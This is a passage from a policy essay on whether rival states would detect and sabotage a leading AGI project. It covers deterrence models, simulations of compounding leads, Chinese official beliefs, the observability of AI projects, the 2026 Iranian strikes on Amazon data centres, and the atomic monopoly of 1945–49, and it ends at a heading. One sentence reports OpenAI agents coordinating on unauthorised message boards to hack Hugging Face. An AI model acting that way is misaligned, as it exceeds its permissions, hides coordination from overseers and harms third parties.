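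Cooperation is more likely if each country can respond to what the other has done, for instance by accelerating permanently once the other cheats. This threat works only if each country can detect cheating and values future benefits enough.

### What the models leave out

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, a country can only choose its speed. It can't spy, sabotage or attack, so the model shows why countries might race but not when one would stop another. Root's games and the formula at the start of this section include intervention but simplify it.

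In the formula, for example, a failed attack only wastes C. In reality, it might also make a leader that would have been merciful want revenge. If a failed attack raises h from 0.5 to 0.8, the rival's expected loss in the first example is 20 without an attack and 21 with one (16 plus the cost of 5), so attacking now makes the rival worse off.

When a project threatens more than one government, each also has a reason to leave the job of stopping it to another. If the United States disabled a Chinese project, for example, Russia would benefit without contributing. And if several projects are almost equally advanced, stopping one of them achieves much less.

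A ruling faction's interests can also differ from its country's. Powell shows that such a faction may choose war when victory would help it stay in power, even though both countries would do better to settle. He also shows that a state may fight because deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A government facing decades of expensive AI defences might reason the same way.

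Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model also leaves out several possibilities. The second country to reach AGI might benefit from the first one's mistakes. Early accidents might turn the public against AI and slow down the country that had hurried. One country might gain more than the other from winning, or suffer less if something went wrong. One might also see the other's move before making its own.

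They also assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks and rewards alike. Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more for deterrence than how fast it is actually approaching. Suppose American officials put q at 0.1 and Chinese officials put it at 0.4. In the first example, where an attack is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds 5, the Americans would calculate a benefit of 2.5 and the Chinese 10. The Americans could then sincerely see no reason for an attack that the Chinese thought worthwhile.

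## Whether rivals expect the winner to dominate

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs matter more than the actual pace of progress. If so, whether the first group to build AGI could dominate its rivals is a separate question from whether the rivals believe it could. Only the belief directly drives their behaviour, since a government that wrongly expects to be subjugated has the same reason to attack as one that expects it correctly. Starting from this distinction, Patell and Guest think a decisive strategic advantage may well be technically impossible, but that a government that feared a rival would gain one might still go to war.

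The facts still matter, because governments will judge partly by what they see AI do.

### When a lead feeds on itself

RAND's Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when an early lead in AGI would fade and when it would grow by itself. The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they own. Better AI is easier to adopt, wider use produces experience that improves it, and the income pays for more hardware. The follower narrows the gaps by copying and investing. Sytsma gave the leader a head start of three to 24 months, ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen strengths for these forces, and looked at the results after 20 years.

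In about a fifth of the runs, the lead tended to fade. In about half, the leader ended with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest, the gap was still growing, but the leader was only about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made the 100-fold gap more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for one parameter, which determines whether a lead in AI quality speeds up its own growth. Sytsma let it vary evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, and any value above zero makes progress self-reinforcing. More than 60% of the runs therefore had self-reinforcing AI progress built in, and these account for 96% of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap. The timing is more informative. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the leader took about ten years on average to become 100 times richer, so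 the follower would have years to notice. Sytsma also does not claim that a country that rich could compel others to obey it.

The value of 0.50 comes from a short calculation:

rate = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4.

Here 1.4 is the recent yearly growth rate of AI software progress, which corresponds to doubling every six months. Automating AI research multiplies that rate by m. Only a share s of software progress affects the quality of the AI, and rivals fail to copy a share θ of the extra speed. Sytsma assumes that s is a half, θ is a quarter and m is 4, which gives a rate of about 0.53, so the leader's advantage in quality would grow by nearly 70% a year.

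The 4 is an assumption, taken from the middle of a range of 3 to 6 that other researchers proposed for fully automated AI research. The latest evidence supports a lower figure. METR estimated a doubling for Anthropic, and only on well-specified tasks. With m at 2, the formula gives a rate of 0.175, and the leader's advantage grows by about 19% a year. The lead still widens, but it would for any m above 1, because the formula then gives a positive rate. The formula also assumes that only the leader has automated its research. If Chinese companies get a similar boost from their own AI, much of the leader's gain disappears.

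### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead range from two months to more than six. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (May 2026) finds the gap narrower than test scores suggest but gives no number. According to the report, the clearest American advantage is in hardware, while China is ahead in energy.

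The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) gives a longer estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Writing on 2 June, he says the United States will have Mythos, an Anthropic model that is extremely good at finding software flaws, for at least six months before China has an equivalent. He says Anthropic expected others to match it within six to 18 months.

These figures measure different things. A country can be two months behind on general tests and much further behind in one dangerous ability, especially if the leading company gives its model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A government that fears a sudden cyberattack will care more about the gap in that ability.

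The lead may also grow. In May 2026, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028. To do so, they would have to enforce their chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training models on the outputs of American ones.

### What the winner would still have to do

Other researchers share Fearon's doubt that AGI would let its owner escape nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani, Mitre and colleagues, and a forthcoming paper by Coates to show that escaping retaliation would require meeting many demanding technical conditions. Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not bring a decisive advantage.

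Submarines and mobile missile launchers are the hardest targets to destroy, because they survive by moving and hiding. Suppose a country has 100 of them and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. The attacker would then have only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.95% chance against each one. A single surviving submarine might carry enough warheads to ruin several cities.

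This calculation assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. But a cyberattack on the command network might disable every launcher at once, which is why people who believe in a decisive advantage emphasize cyberweapons so heavily. The defender's best response is to keep its launchers able to act without the network, though this is dangerous because it gives more people the power to start a nuclear war.

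The leader also needs time to prepare an attack. Suppose a leader with AGI needs 24 months to build and deploy enough sensors, interceptors and cyberweapons to disarm its rival. By Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's inequality, a six-month lead is enough only if the rival needs more than 18 months to prepare a defence. AGI might shorten the 24 months, but building factories and running military exercises would still take time, even with perfect designs.

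Dominance might also come through wealth and influence. Stokes's report for CNAS names five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- more influence over what people around the world read and believe;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control;
- political effects that follow from the others.

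The fourth could easily weaken the country that has AGI, and so could the fifth if, for example, many of that country's citizens lost their jobs.

History gives some support to the view that AGI would shift power slowly. OpenAI says in a paper on international security that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often changed the global balance of power more than specific weapons have. If AGI follows that pattern, its owner will gain a great deal, but over decades, so rivals will have time to adapt. The Asia Society paper goes further and argues that AI has no finish line, because competitors will copy each advance.

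According to AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough that the leader can defend from imitators. A self-improving AI might be one. The essay considers this unlikely, partly because Chinese companies have stayed only months behind. But they have done so while humans still directed AI research, so their record is a poor guide to what would happen once AI directed it.

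A quick and complete victory over a nuclear power looks unlikely if the leading group's lead in AI stays close to its present size. A lasting economic advantage seems much more plausible, but it would give rivals less reason to risk a war.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

At a CNAS event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why American progress in AI had not done more to destabilise relations with China. He said that if he were Xi Jinping and believed what the leading companies were saying, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the panel largely failed to answer him.

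Chinese leaders may not have seen AI as a contest with a winner. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that when Beijing drew up its national AI plan in 2017, officials thought mainly of specific uses such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) found that Chinese policy discussion still centred on economic and industrial uses. The government wanted AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. According to American Affairs, perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. Countries that were late to adopt electricity became poorer than their neighbours but did not necessarily fall under their control.

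Others in China take AGI seriously but doubt that the Americans are on the right path to it. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes a nationwide, government-supported effort to develop AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings, for instance in robots. Supporters of this approach tend to think that larger language models won't lead to AGI, so they might not be very alarmed when American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

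When rivals expect AGI to arrive may also matter. After the success of ChatGPT, The Wire China reported that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon, and that the country's top leaders might not want it.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disagrees. It points out that Beijing and other local governments began AGI programmes in 2020, and that by August 2025 a national plan for spreading AI through the economy included targets linked to AGI. In its account, the leadership wants both breakthroughs and wide adoption and thinks each helps the other. The emphasis on adoption is therefore not proof that the leadership is indifferent to AGI. But these programmes are evidence only of wanting AGI, not of expecting the first country that builds it to rule the others.

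Stokes interprets China's approach through four lenses and thinks each captures part of it. He calls the result "a messy and still-developing mix", which seems right given how much the other accounts differ. There may therefore be no single Chinese belief for American strategists to discover. An industry official, a general and an AI researcher could each believe something different, and in a crisis much would depend on whom Xi listened to.

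This is a problem for MAIM, whose argument Delaney breaks into three claims. The first is that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. This claim is based mostly on what American authors think a Chinese leader ought to fear. There seems to be no prominent Chinese reply to MAIM that would confirm or refute it. The Global Times editorial responded to Stokes's discussion of air strikes, and it expressed anger at the threat but no dread about AGI. A contributor to a publication by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, was more conciliatory, writing that many experts on both sides share similar concerns about AI and increasingly recognise that some of its risks are too large for one country to handle.

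According to a 2025 study by Xiao, quoted by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers linked Google DeepMind to American state power. These researchers would probably see an American company's AGI as America's. But that doesn't show that they expected such an AGI to be decisive, and the example was only a program for playing Go.

### What changed in 2026

In 2026, Chinese leaders appeared to take AI, and probably AGI, more seriously. On 20 January, Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making" transformation and compared it to the industrial revolution, according to OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026). In March, the legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which promises "extraordinary measures" to make China a leader in AI and other technologies. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy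 agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. By August, Stokes judged that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing.

After encouraging innovation in several kinds of AI, the five-year plan says that China should explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that this takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and infers that its drafters probably don't understand what AGI means. A commenter replied that the phrase had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose" was the better translation. Another participant argued that a five-year plan carries more weight than those earlier documents because it often affects officials' promotions.

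*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* takes a middle position, treating the reference as notable but arguing that its careful, brief wording suggests Beijing is still focused on nearer-term applications. The sentence probably can't support a stronger conclusion than that, and even the strongest translation doesn't mention a winner.

The plan may also reflect growing confidence. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), many researchers noticed this confidence in the plan's tone. One researcher, Meicen Sun, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials had mostly worried about falling too far behind the United States. A government can come to value AGI more and still fear an American monopoly less, if it also believes it can keep up. In the formula from the previous section, these changes move q, the chance that the leading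 project brings dominance, in opposite directions.

Mythos may have shaken that confidence. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China called it a "reverse DeepSeek", after the Chinese model that startled Americans in January 2025. Ferguson thinks Beijing must feel considerable and rational insecurity. He cites an article by Chen Yixin, the head of China's state security ministry, that calls for more work to prevent risks from frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. Ferguson suggests that China may be considering a pre-emptive move, most obviously against Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist, which might make an invasion or blockade unnecessary.

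This scenario is a useful reminder that a rival could attack the leader's supplies instead of its data centres, but it is weak evidence of Chinese beliefs. The lines Ferguson quotes from Chen don't mention AGI or American dominance, and most governments want protection from new technologies. Ferguson mainly infers what Xi must think from what the United States can do.

All of this evidence comes from public documents, speeches and outside interpretation. Chinese leaders might play down AGI in public to avoid alarming Washington, or praise it to encourage their own companies. The direction of opinion in 2026 is reasonably clear, but no public evidence shows that China's leaders expect an American singleton.

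### Why it may be dangerous to convince them

Believing that AGI is near doesn't by itself make a government hostile. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that the Commission had once thought AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year." Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote her in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, where they argue that Europe is badly unprepared. They call for a plan to prepare for AGI and recommend that the Commission begin by ordering a report. A country that expects its rival to use AGI against it has more reason to be hostile.

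A small change in belief can give such a country a reason to intervene. With the other numbers from the first example in the previous section, intervening is the better choice once the rival puts the chance of dominance above 20%. If someone persuaded its leaders to raise their estimate from 15% to 25%, they would gain a reason to attack that they didn't have before.

Most of the people who argue that AGI is decisive are trying to persuade Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the belief spread there that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. One step was a 2021 report by a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, who later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Officials now use the same language. Secretary Burgum says in a clip played in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* that the United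 States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Ferguson quotes a March 2026 White House document that refers to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance".

Such language helps win money for data centres and support for export controls, but Beijing can read it too. It suggests that AI brings dominance and that the United States wants it, so it could raise both q and h, the chance that dominance would ruin the rival. Chinese analysts who see American companies as part of the state may well interpret Anthropic's call to lock in a lead as government policy.

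Like talk of victory, warnings that nobody may be able to control AGI give a rival a reason to stop the leading project, but they also give every government a reason to slow down its own. Xi and Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. That channel would be a better place for such warnings than a speech about winning.

Keeping quiet is also risky, because a government that doubts the power of AGI may change its mind suddenly, after a shock like Mythos, when milder measures no longer work. Sytsma modeled how well a follower could hold back a leader that was already five times richer by restricting its access to chips and other supplies. Without self-reinforcing AI progress, the strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. With self-reinforcing progress, the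 figure was only 12%, or about 25% if the restrictions started earlier. The model leaves out sabotage and war, but a government that discovered its restrictions had come too late would have more reason to consider both.

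## Whether rivals could detect the project in time and disable it

A government that fears the leading project has to find out how close the project is to success and have some way to stop it, and it can fail at either step. An attack would not work if it hit the wrong data centre or came after the AI had become powerful enough to defend itself.

### What outsiders can see

The largest AI projects are conspicuous because they need huge buildings, a great deal of electricity and vast numbers of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. A foreign agency can also follow where researchers work and what they publish, and anyone can test a model once it is on sale.

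| What outsiders can observe | What they can infer | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and power supply | How much computing the project could use | How much goes to research and how much to customers |
| Chip purchases | How fast the project can grow | What the chips are for |
| Researchers' jobs and publications | Which problems the company is working on | What it has discovered but not published |
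| Models on sale | The least its AI can do | How much better its unreleased AI is |

MAIM depends on rivals recognising a dangerous project before it succeeds. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The MAIM proposal emphasises computing power, chips and data centres. Arnold thinks these may be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and better ways of learning from data could matter as much, and satellites can't photograph them.

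Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less than American companies had on their best models and used much less infrastructure. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A government that estimates a rival's capabilities by counting its chips can evidently be badly wrong. But R1 is weaker evidence that a company could secretly take a decisive lead, because DeepSeek published the model, and it brought the company close to its American rivals but not ahead of them.

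Anthropic provided a clearer case in 2026 of a company holding a better model than it sold. It announced Mythos in April but had limited its release by May because it considered the model too powerful for the general public, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). A foreign agency that judged Anthropic only by the models on general sale would have underestimated the company's ability to find software flaws, which a cyberattack requires. The agency could avoid this mistake because Anthropic had announced the model, but a company that wanted to hide a model could say nothing about it.

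Spies can fill some of these gaps, and China is probably better placed to use them than the United States. Arnold thinks Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate than the poorly guarded American ones, partly because the Chinese government can watch its citizens with few restrictions, though many Chinese companies publish their models openly. Stokes adds that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to gather technological secrets. If the leading project is American, the rival with the strongest motive to stop it may also be the one best able to observe it, which weakens the observability objection in the case people discuss most.

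Delaney notes that China could form an accurate picture of American AI and still fail to predict its effects, because nobody has experience of such a technology.

### No equivalent of a nuclear test

AI research has no equivalent of a nuclear test, a single event that distant instruments can detect and that is hard to mistake for anything else. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from the Modern War Institute at the West Point military academy, lists "threshold observability" among the limits of the nuclear analogy. It disputes the common assumption among strategists that great powers will follow each other's progress closely enough to recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrives.

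Stokes's report for CNAS divides the race to AGI into four phases, each calling for different choices: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. But the report concedes that the phases may blur together. A government could then be in the second phase, when an attack might still work, but believe it was in the first.

A leader could exploit this through what Delaney calls salami-slicing, adding computing power and enlarging its training runs a little at a time so that no single step looked alarming enough to justify an attack.

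Delaney gives an example of a vague line that still deters. NATO has never said exactly what would make a member state shoot down a Russian aircraft, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if it expected no response. The comparison only partly fits AI, because NATO's radar shows where the aircraft is, and the pilot knows that NATO can see it. A government watching an AI project would have both a vague line and a poor idea of how close the project was to it.

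### False alarms and attacks that come too late

Arnold describes two mistakes a government might make. In the first, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is rushing towards superintelligence, when it is really preparing a national cloud-computing service. They sabotage a harmless project and China retaliates. In the second, American agencies miss a powerful new model design, and China builds superintelligence before anyone responds.

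Without better information, an agency can make one of these mistakes less often only by making the other more often. The number of projects adds to the problem. Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies building frontier models, several of them spread over many sites. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China watches twelve companies and each year has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that any one of them is about to succeed. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% in one year and about 95% over five. Demanding stronger evidence might cut the 5% to 1%, and the yearly chance of a false alarm to 11%, but the agency would then miss more of the real breakthroughs. Leaders would not act on every alarm.

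Rivals could also get an accurate warning too late. Suppose a project needs nine months of automated research before rivals can no longer disable it. If spies find the first good evidence after four months, analysts take two more to agree on what it means, and leaders take another two to decide and prepare, the rival government can act after eight months. If the research takes only six months, the same government is two months too late, even though it wasn't careless.

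Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once its project looks close to success, and so tries to attack first. This fear seems overstated for AI projects alone. Wrecking a rival's data centres doesn't remove its missiles or its hackers, so the rival could still strike the attacker's own project. The spiral is more plausible if each side thinks attacking first would also give it a lasting lead.

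A leading group that expects sabotage has good reason to seem less advanced than it is. It can tighten secrecy, hunt for spies and spread false information, perhaps with the help of its own AI. Companies also have an incentive to seem more advanced, because claims of rapid progress attract investors and customers. A foreign analyst may have to judge whether a company is exaggerating its progress, and whether its silence means failure or success.

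Even a leader that wanted to reassure its rivals would hesitate to let them spy on its project, since spies who can monitor a project can often steal from it too. Delaney points out that people who want MAIM to work might advise companies against adopting the highest level of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments could monitor their projects. A company that took this advice would make it easier for competitors to copy its best model.

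Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself and expect MAIM to reduce them. States would use the months or years of a recursion to talk, inspect and escalate gradually, and the leader would learn from an early act of minor sabotage that it had crossed a line. They say recent work on verification gives an early but promising picture of how inspections could work. They fear the alternative, a secretive and heavily fortified race in which governments would know even less and panic more easily.

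They are right that abandoning MAIM would not give any state better intelligence. But a state that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects is under pressure to act on doubtful evidence that it might otherwise have filed away. Much of the remedy is also unfinished. Arnold observes that *Superintelligence Strategy* leaves AI-assisted verification of dispersed projects to the far future, when progress may already have passed the thresholds that matter. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise accepts that states won't sit idle but argues that MAIM's redlines are unclear and impossible to monitor.

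Poor visibility therefore hinders missile strikes more than cyberattacks. A leader might approve a cheap, deniable cyberattack on suspicion alone, but could not easily justify a missile strike on the same evidence. By the time the evidence was strong enough, the strike might be too late.

### Whether an attack would stop a project or only delay it

Rivals that detected the project would also have to do enough damage to disable it. An AI project consists of chips, people, knowledge and the weights of its models, and an attack on a data centre mainly destroys chips. Weights are computer files, so if the owner keeps copies at other sites, the model survives the loss of any one building, and the researchers still know how they made it.

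Spare computing power also protects a project. Suppose a company uses 40% of its chips for research and 60% to serve customers. If it was willing to cut off customers and the remaining chips suited the work, an attacker would have to destroy more than 60% of its chips to slow research. A government that took over the company in an emergency could add competitors' chips.

This example assumes that the surviving chips can do the same job, which may not be true. A large training run needs many chips working closely together, and the surviving ones may be scattered across different buildings. Delaney notes that computing for AI is still highly centralised and relatively easy to damage, though hardened underground sites and training spread over many locations could change this. These defences would take time and money to build, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a company which tried to protect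 everything would fall behind its competitors. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best hardware for months or years, which could delay the replacement of damaged equipment.

Sabotage might also work by making the leader distrust its own AI. If a rival had secretly tampered with a model, or claimed that it had, the leader's generals might refuse to rely on that model for anything important. Delaney thinks this could make it harder to gain a decisive advantage even if training continued. Such a claim would be easy to make, but a leader who had heard it several times would probably start to ignore it.

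MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a state from making progress in AI, and this seems right for a determined great power. But a rival may only need to delay it. If China is six months behind and sabotage delays the United States by six months, China catches up. If China is two years behind, the same delay leaves it 18 months behind, and it would have to attack again against better defences. Sabotage is therefore most useful to a close second, which also has the best chance of catching up without it. And if several American companies are almost level with each other, China would have to delay all of them.

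### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

The best evidence of what physical attacks do to large data centres comes from the Gulf. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel bombed cities across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and against Gulf states that host American bases.

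On 1 March, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. Several large Emirati banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruption.

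Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones of one or more data centres. Each zone has its own power and cooling, so that a region can survive the loss of one zone. The attack disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once. Bahrain lost one zone in March and another in April, after which the whole region became unavailable.

On 15 September, more than six months after the first attack, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the Emirati zones. According to The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026), Amazon expected to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. It was still working on the other damaged parts of the Emirati region.

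Most customers didn't have to wait for repairs, because they restored backups or copied their data to other regions. *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, says that Amazon began advising customers in Bahrain to leave after the first zone failed, and that most had left before the second failed. Amazon could not recover data that existed only in the zones it had abandoned.

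Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had attacked the Bahrain site because Amazon hosted work for the American military there. Amazon declined to comment. Haranas (2026) reports the same stated motive in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. An American Air Force contractor said the government keeps its classified work in facilities inside the United States, though some contractors' data at the damaged sites might have been affected. The attacks were part of a wider war, and Iran did not claim to be stopping an AI project. The reported disruption was to banking, payments and deliveries rather than to the training of a leading model.

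The attacks are still somewhat relevant to sabotage. A few drones disabled commercial data centres for longer than the entire American lead over China in AI, by some estimates. Amazon had planned for the loss of one zone in a region, but the attacks damaged several. Most of the customers' work survived, though, because they had copies of their data and could run their workloads elsewhere.

A leading AI project could easily keep copies of its work, but would find it harder to find somewhere else to continue it. A bank needs only modest computing power to restore its services in another region, whereas a large training run might need a whole new data centre. Haranas quotes the head of a company that works with Amazon as saying that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for AI is. An attack on the data centre hosting a crucial training run might therefore cause a much longer delay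 than most of Amazon's customers suffered.

Governments have also had time to learn from the attacks. Reuters reported in September that the United Arab Emirates was revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed sites and underground or blast-resistant buildings. The country had not yet built any of these, and Hendrycks and Khoja may be right that such designs are difficult. But a rival that plans to strike an AI project several years from now can't assume its targets will be as exposed as Amazon's were.

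### The danger of war with a nuclear power

Iran was already at war with the United States when it hit Amazon's data centres, so the attack added relatively little to the danger it faced. China would be striking in peacetime, and Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict. The United States might also mistake a missile strike for a larger attack than China intended, because the US economy and armed forces both depend on AI infrastructure.

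A small chance of general war can outweigh a large benefit. In the first example of the earlier model, intervening averted an expected loss of 10 but caused a loss of 5. Suppose the loss of 5 excludes the risk of general war, and that such a war would be a loss of 100, as bad for the attacker as subjection. A 5% chance of war would then cancel the net gain of 5. A government certain of subjection would accept a greater risk, but only if it were confident that the strike would work.

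Delaney thinks China would be much less likely to choose the more violent options, which run from cyberattacks and covert damage up to missiles and nuclear weapons. Delaney nevertheless gives fairly high odds that China would do something serious:

- a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless;
- if so, a 60% chance that it will launch attacks that delay American AI by at least six months;
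- if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Together these estimates imply about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. The first two alone imply a 42% chance of attacks that do at least six months' damage, and in 40% of those cases the American government would refuse to back down. These are one researcher's guesses, and Burdette and Demelash estimate that the risk of war is low. Still, someone who accepts Delaney's numbers should worry about a confrontation almost as much as about an unopposed singleton.

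Covert sabotage seems to avoid this choice. Cyberattacks between rivals are already routine, but missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. A government that suspects sabotage but can't prove it may prefer to repair the damage quietly, since a public accusation would oblige it to respond.

But the more damage covert sabotage does, the harder it tends to be to hide. One failed training run may look like an ordinary mistake, but after six months of failures the project's leaders will start looking for a culprit, and they may blame a rival even without good evidence. Nobody knows how much hidden damage a nuclear power would tolerate before it treated the sabotage as an act of war. The American generals' hints about answering cyberattacks with nuclear force suggest that even covert sabotage could provoke a severe response.

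The victim might also blame the wrong party. FAS recounts that in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by coordinating on unauthorised message boards. If they had broken into a Chinese AI company instead, Beijing could reasonably have suspected the American government.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a leader even if no one can identify the saboteur. That may be true, but mistaken attribution could still lead to escalation. If a leader wrongly believes China has attacked it, China may suffer retaliation without gaining anything from the sabotage.

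An AI project may be most at risk of open attack during a war that began for reasons unrelated to AI. Delaney suggests that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish. Iran's conduct fits this, since it had not attacked Amazon's data centres before the war but did so within two days of its start.

### Rivals that can neither see nor strike

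Most rivals are not great powers, and a small country may have no satellites or spies that can follow the leading project. Its missiles, if it has any, may not reach the data centres. It would depend on a larger ally for warnings, and that ally might be the country building the AI.

Some smaller states have other kinds of leverage. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea help to make advanced chips and could withhold supplies, though this would hurt their own industries and, in most cases, put them at odds with their main protector. A country that hosts the leader's data centres could shut them down. Hosting also brings risks. Iran attacked facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates because of a war it was fighting with others.

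Russia has nuclear weapons and skilled intelligence services but a weak AI industry, so it can threaten the leader but can't compete with it. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage the project. But a brief delay would do little for a country so far behind, unless it expected to steal the technology in the meantime or wanted to give China time to catch up. Russia would need to stop the project or keep attacking it, and either would be much more dangerous than a single act of sabotage.

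Competing companies know more about the leader's work than most small states do. They hire from the same small group of researchers, use the same suppliers and test one another's products on the day of release. They may be the first to notice that the leader has stopped publishing, or that its products are improving faster than its computing power can explain. But they cannot lawfully attack it. If they take their suspicions to a government, officials will have to consider that a company that is losing gains from having the leader investigated, and so has a reason to exaggerate the danger even when it is real.

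## What states did when a rival was close to the atomic bomb

No government has yet had to decide whether to attack an AI project that might make its owner dominant, but several faced a similar decision about the atomic bomb. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. He also lists many attacks that governments planned or discussed and then dropped.

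### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

Stalin learned of the American atomic bomb project from spies while it was under way, and he responded by copying it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the design that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki. This is the nearest historical match to a great power watching another build a revolutionary weapon first, and it favours the view that rivals compete. But Stalin had no bombers that could reach New Mexico, where the bomb was designed, and he needed American help against Germany until 1945, so we don't know what he would have done with better options.

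American officials had the opposite worry, since they held a monopoly and expected to lose it. Burdette and Demelash think a state in that position is more likely to attack than one that is behind. Some Americans wanted to act. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In Britain, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted.

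The Truman administration had reasons not to attack the Soviet Union. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, too few to be sure of winning, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The nuclear monopoly also gave the United States less control than its advocates had hoped. It did not prevent the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948, and the United States answered the blockade with an airlift.

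The American government also thought it had more time than it did. Its intelligence agencies considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. A government that makes this mistake can miss its chance to attack without ever deciding against it.

Calls for preventive war continued after the Soviet test. In April 1950 NSC 68, a major review of American strategy, rejected the idea, partly because a nuclear attack probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender and partly because many Americans would find it repugnant. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war that June.

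### How Washington considered attacking China's programme

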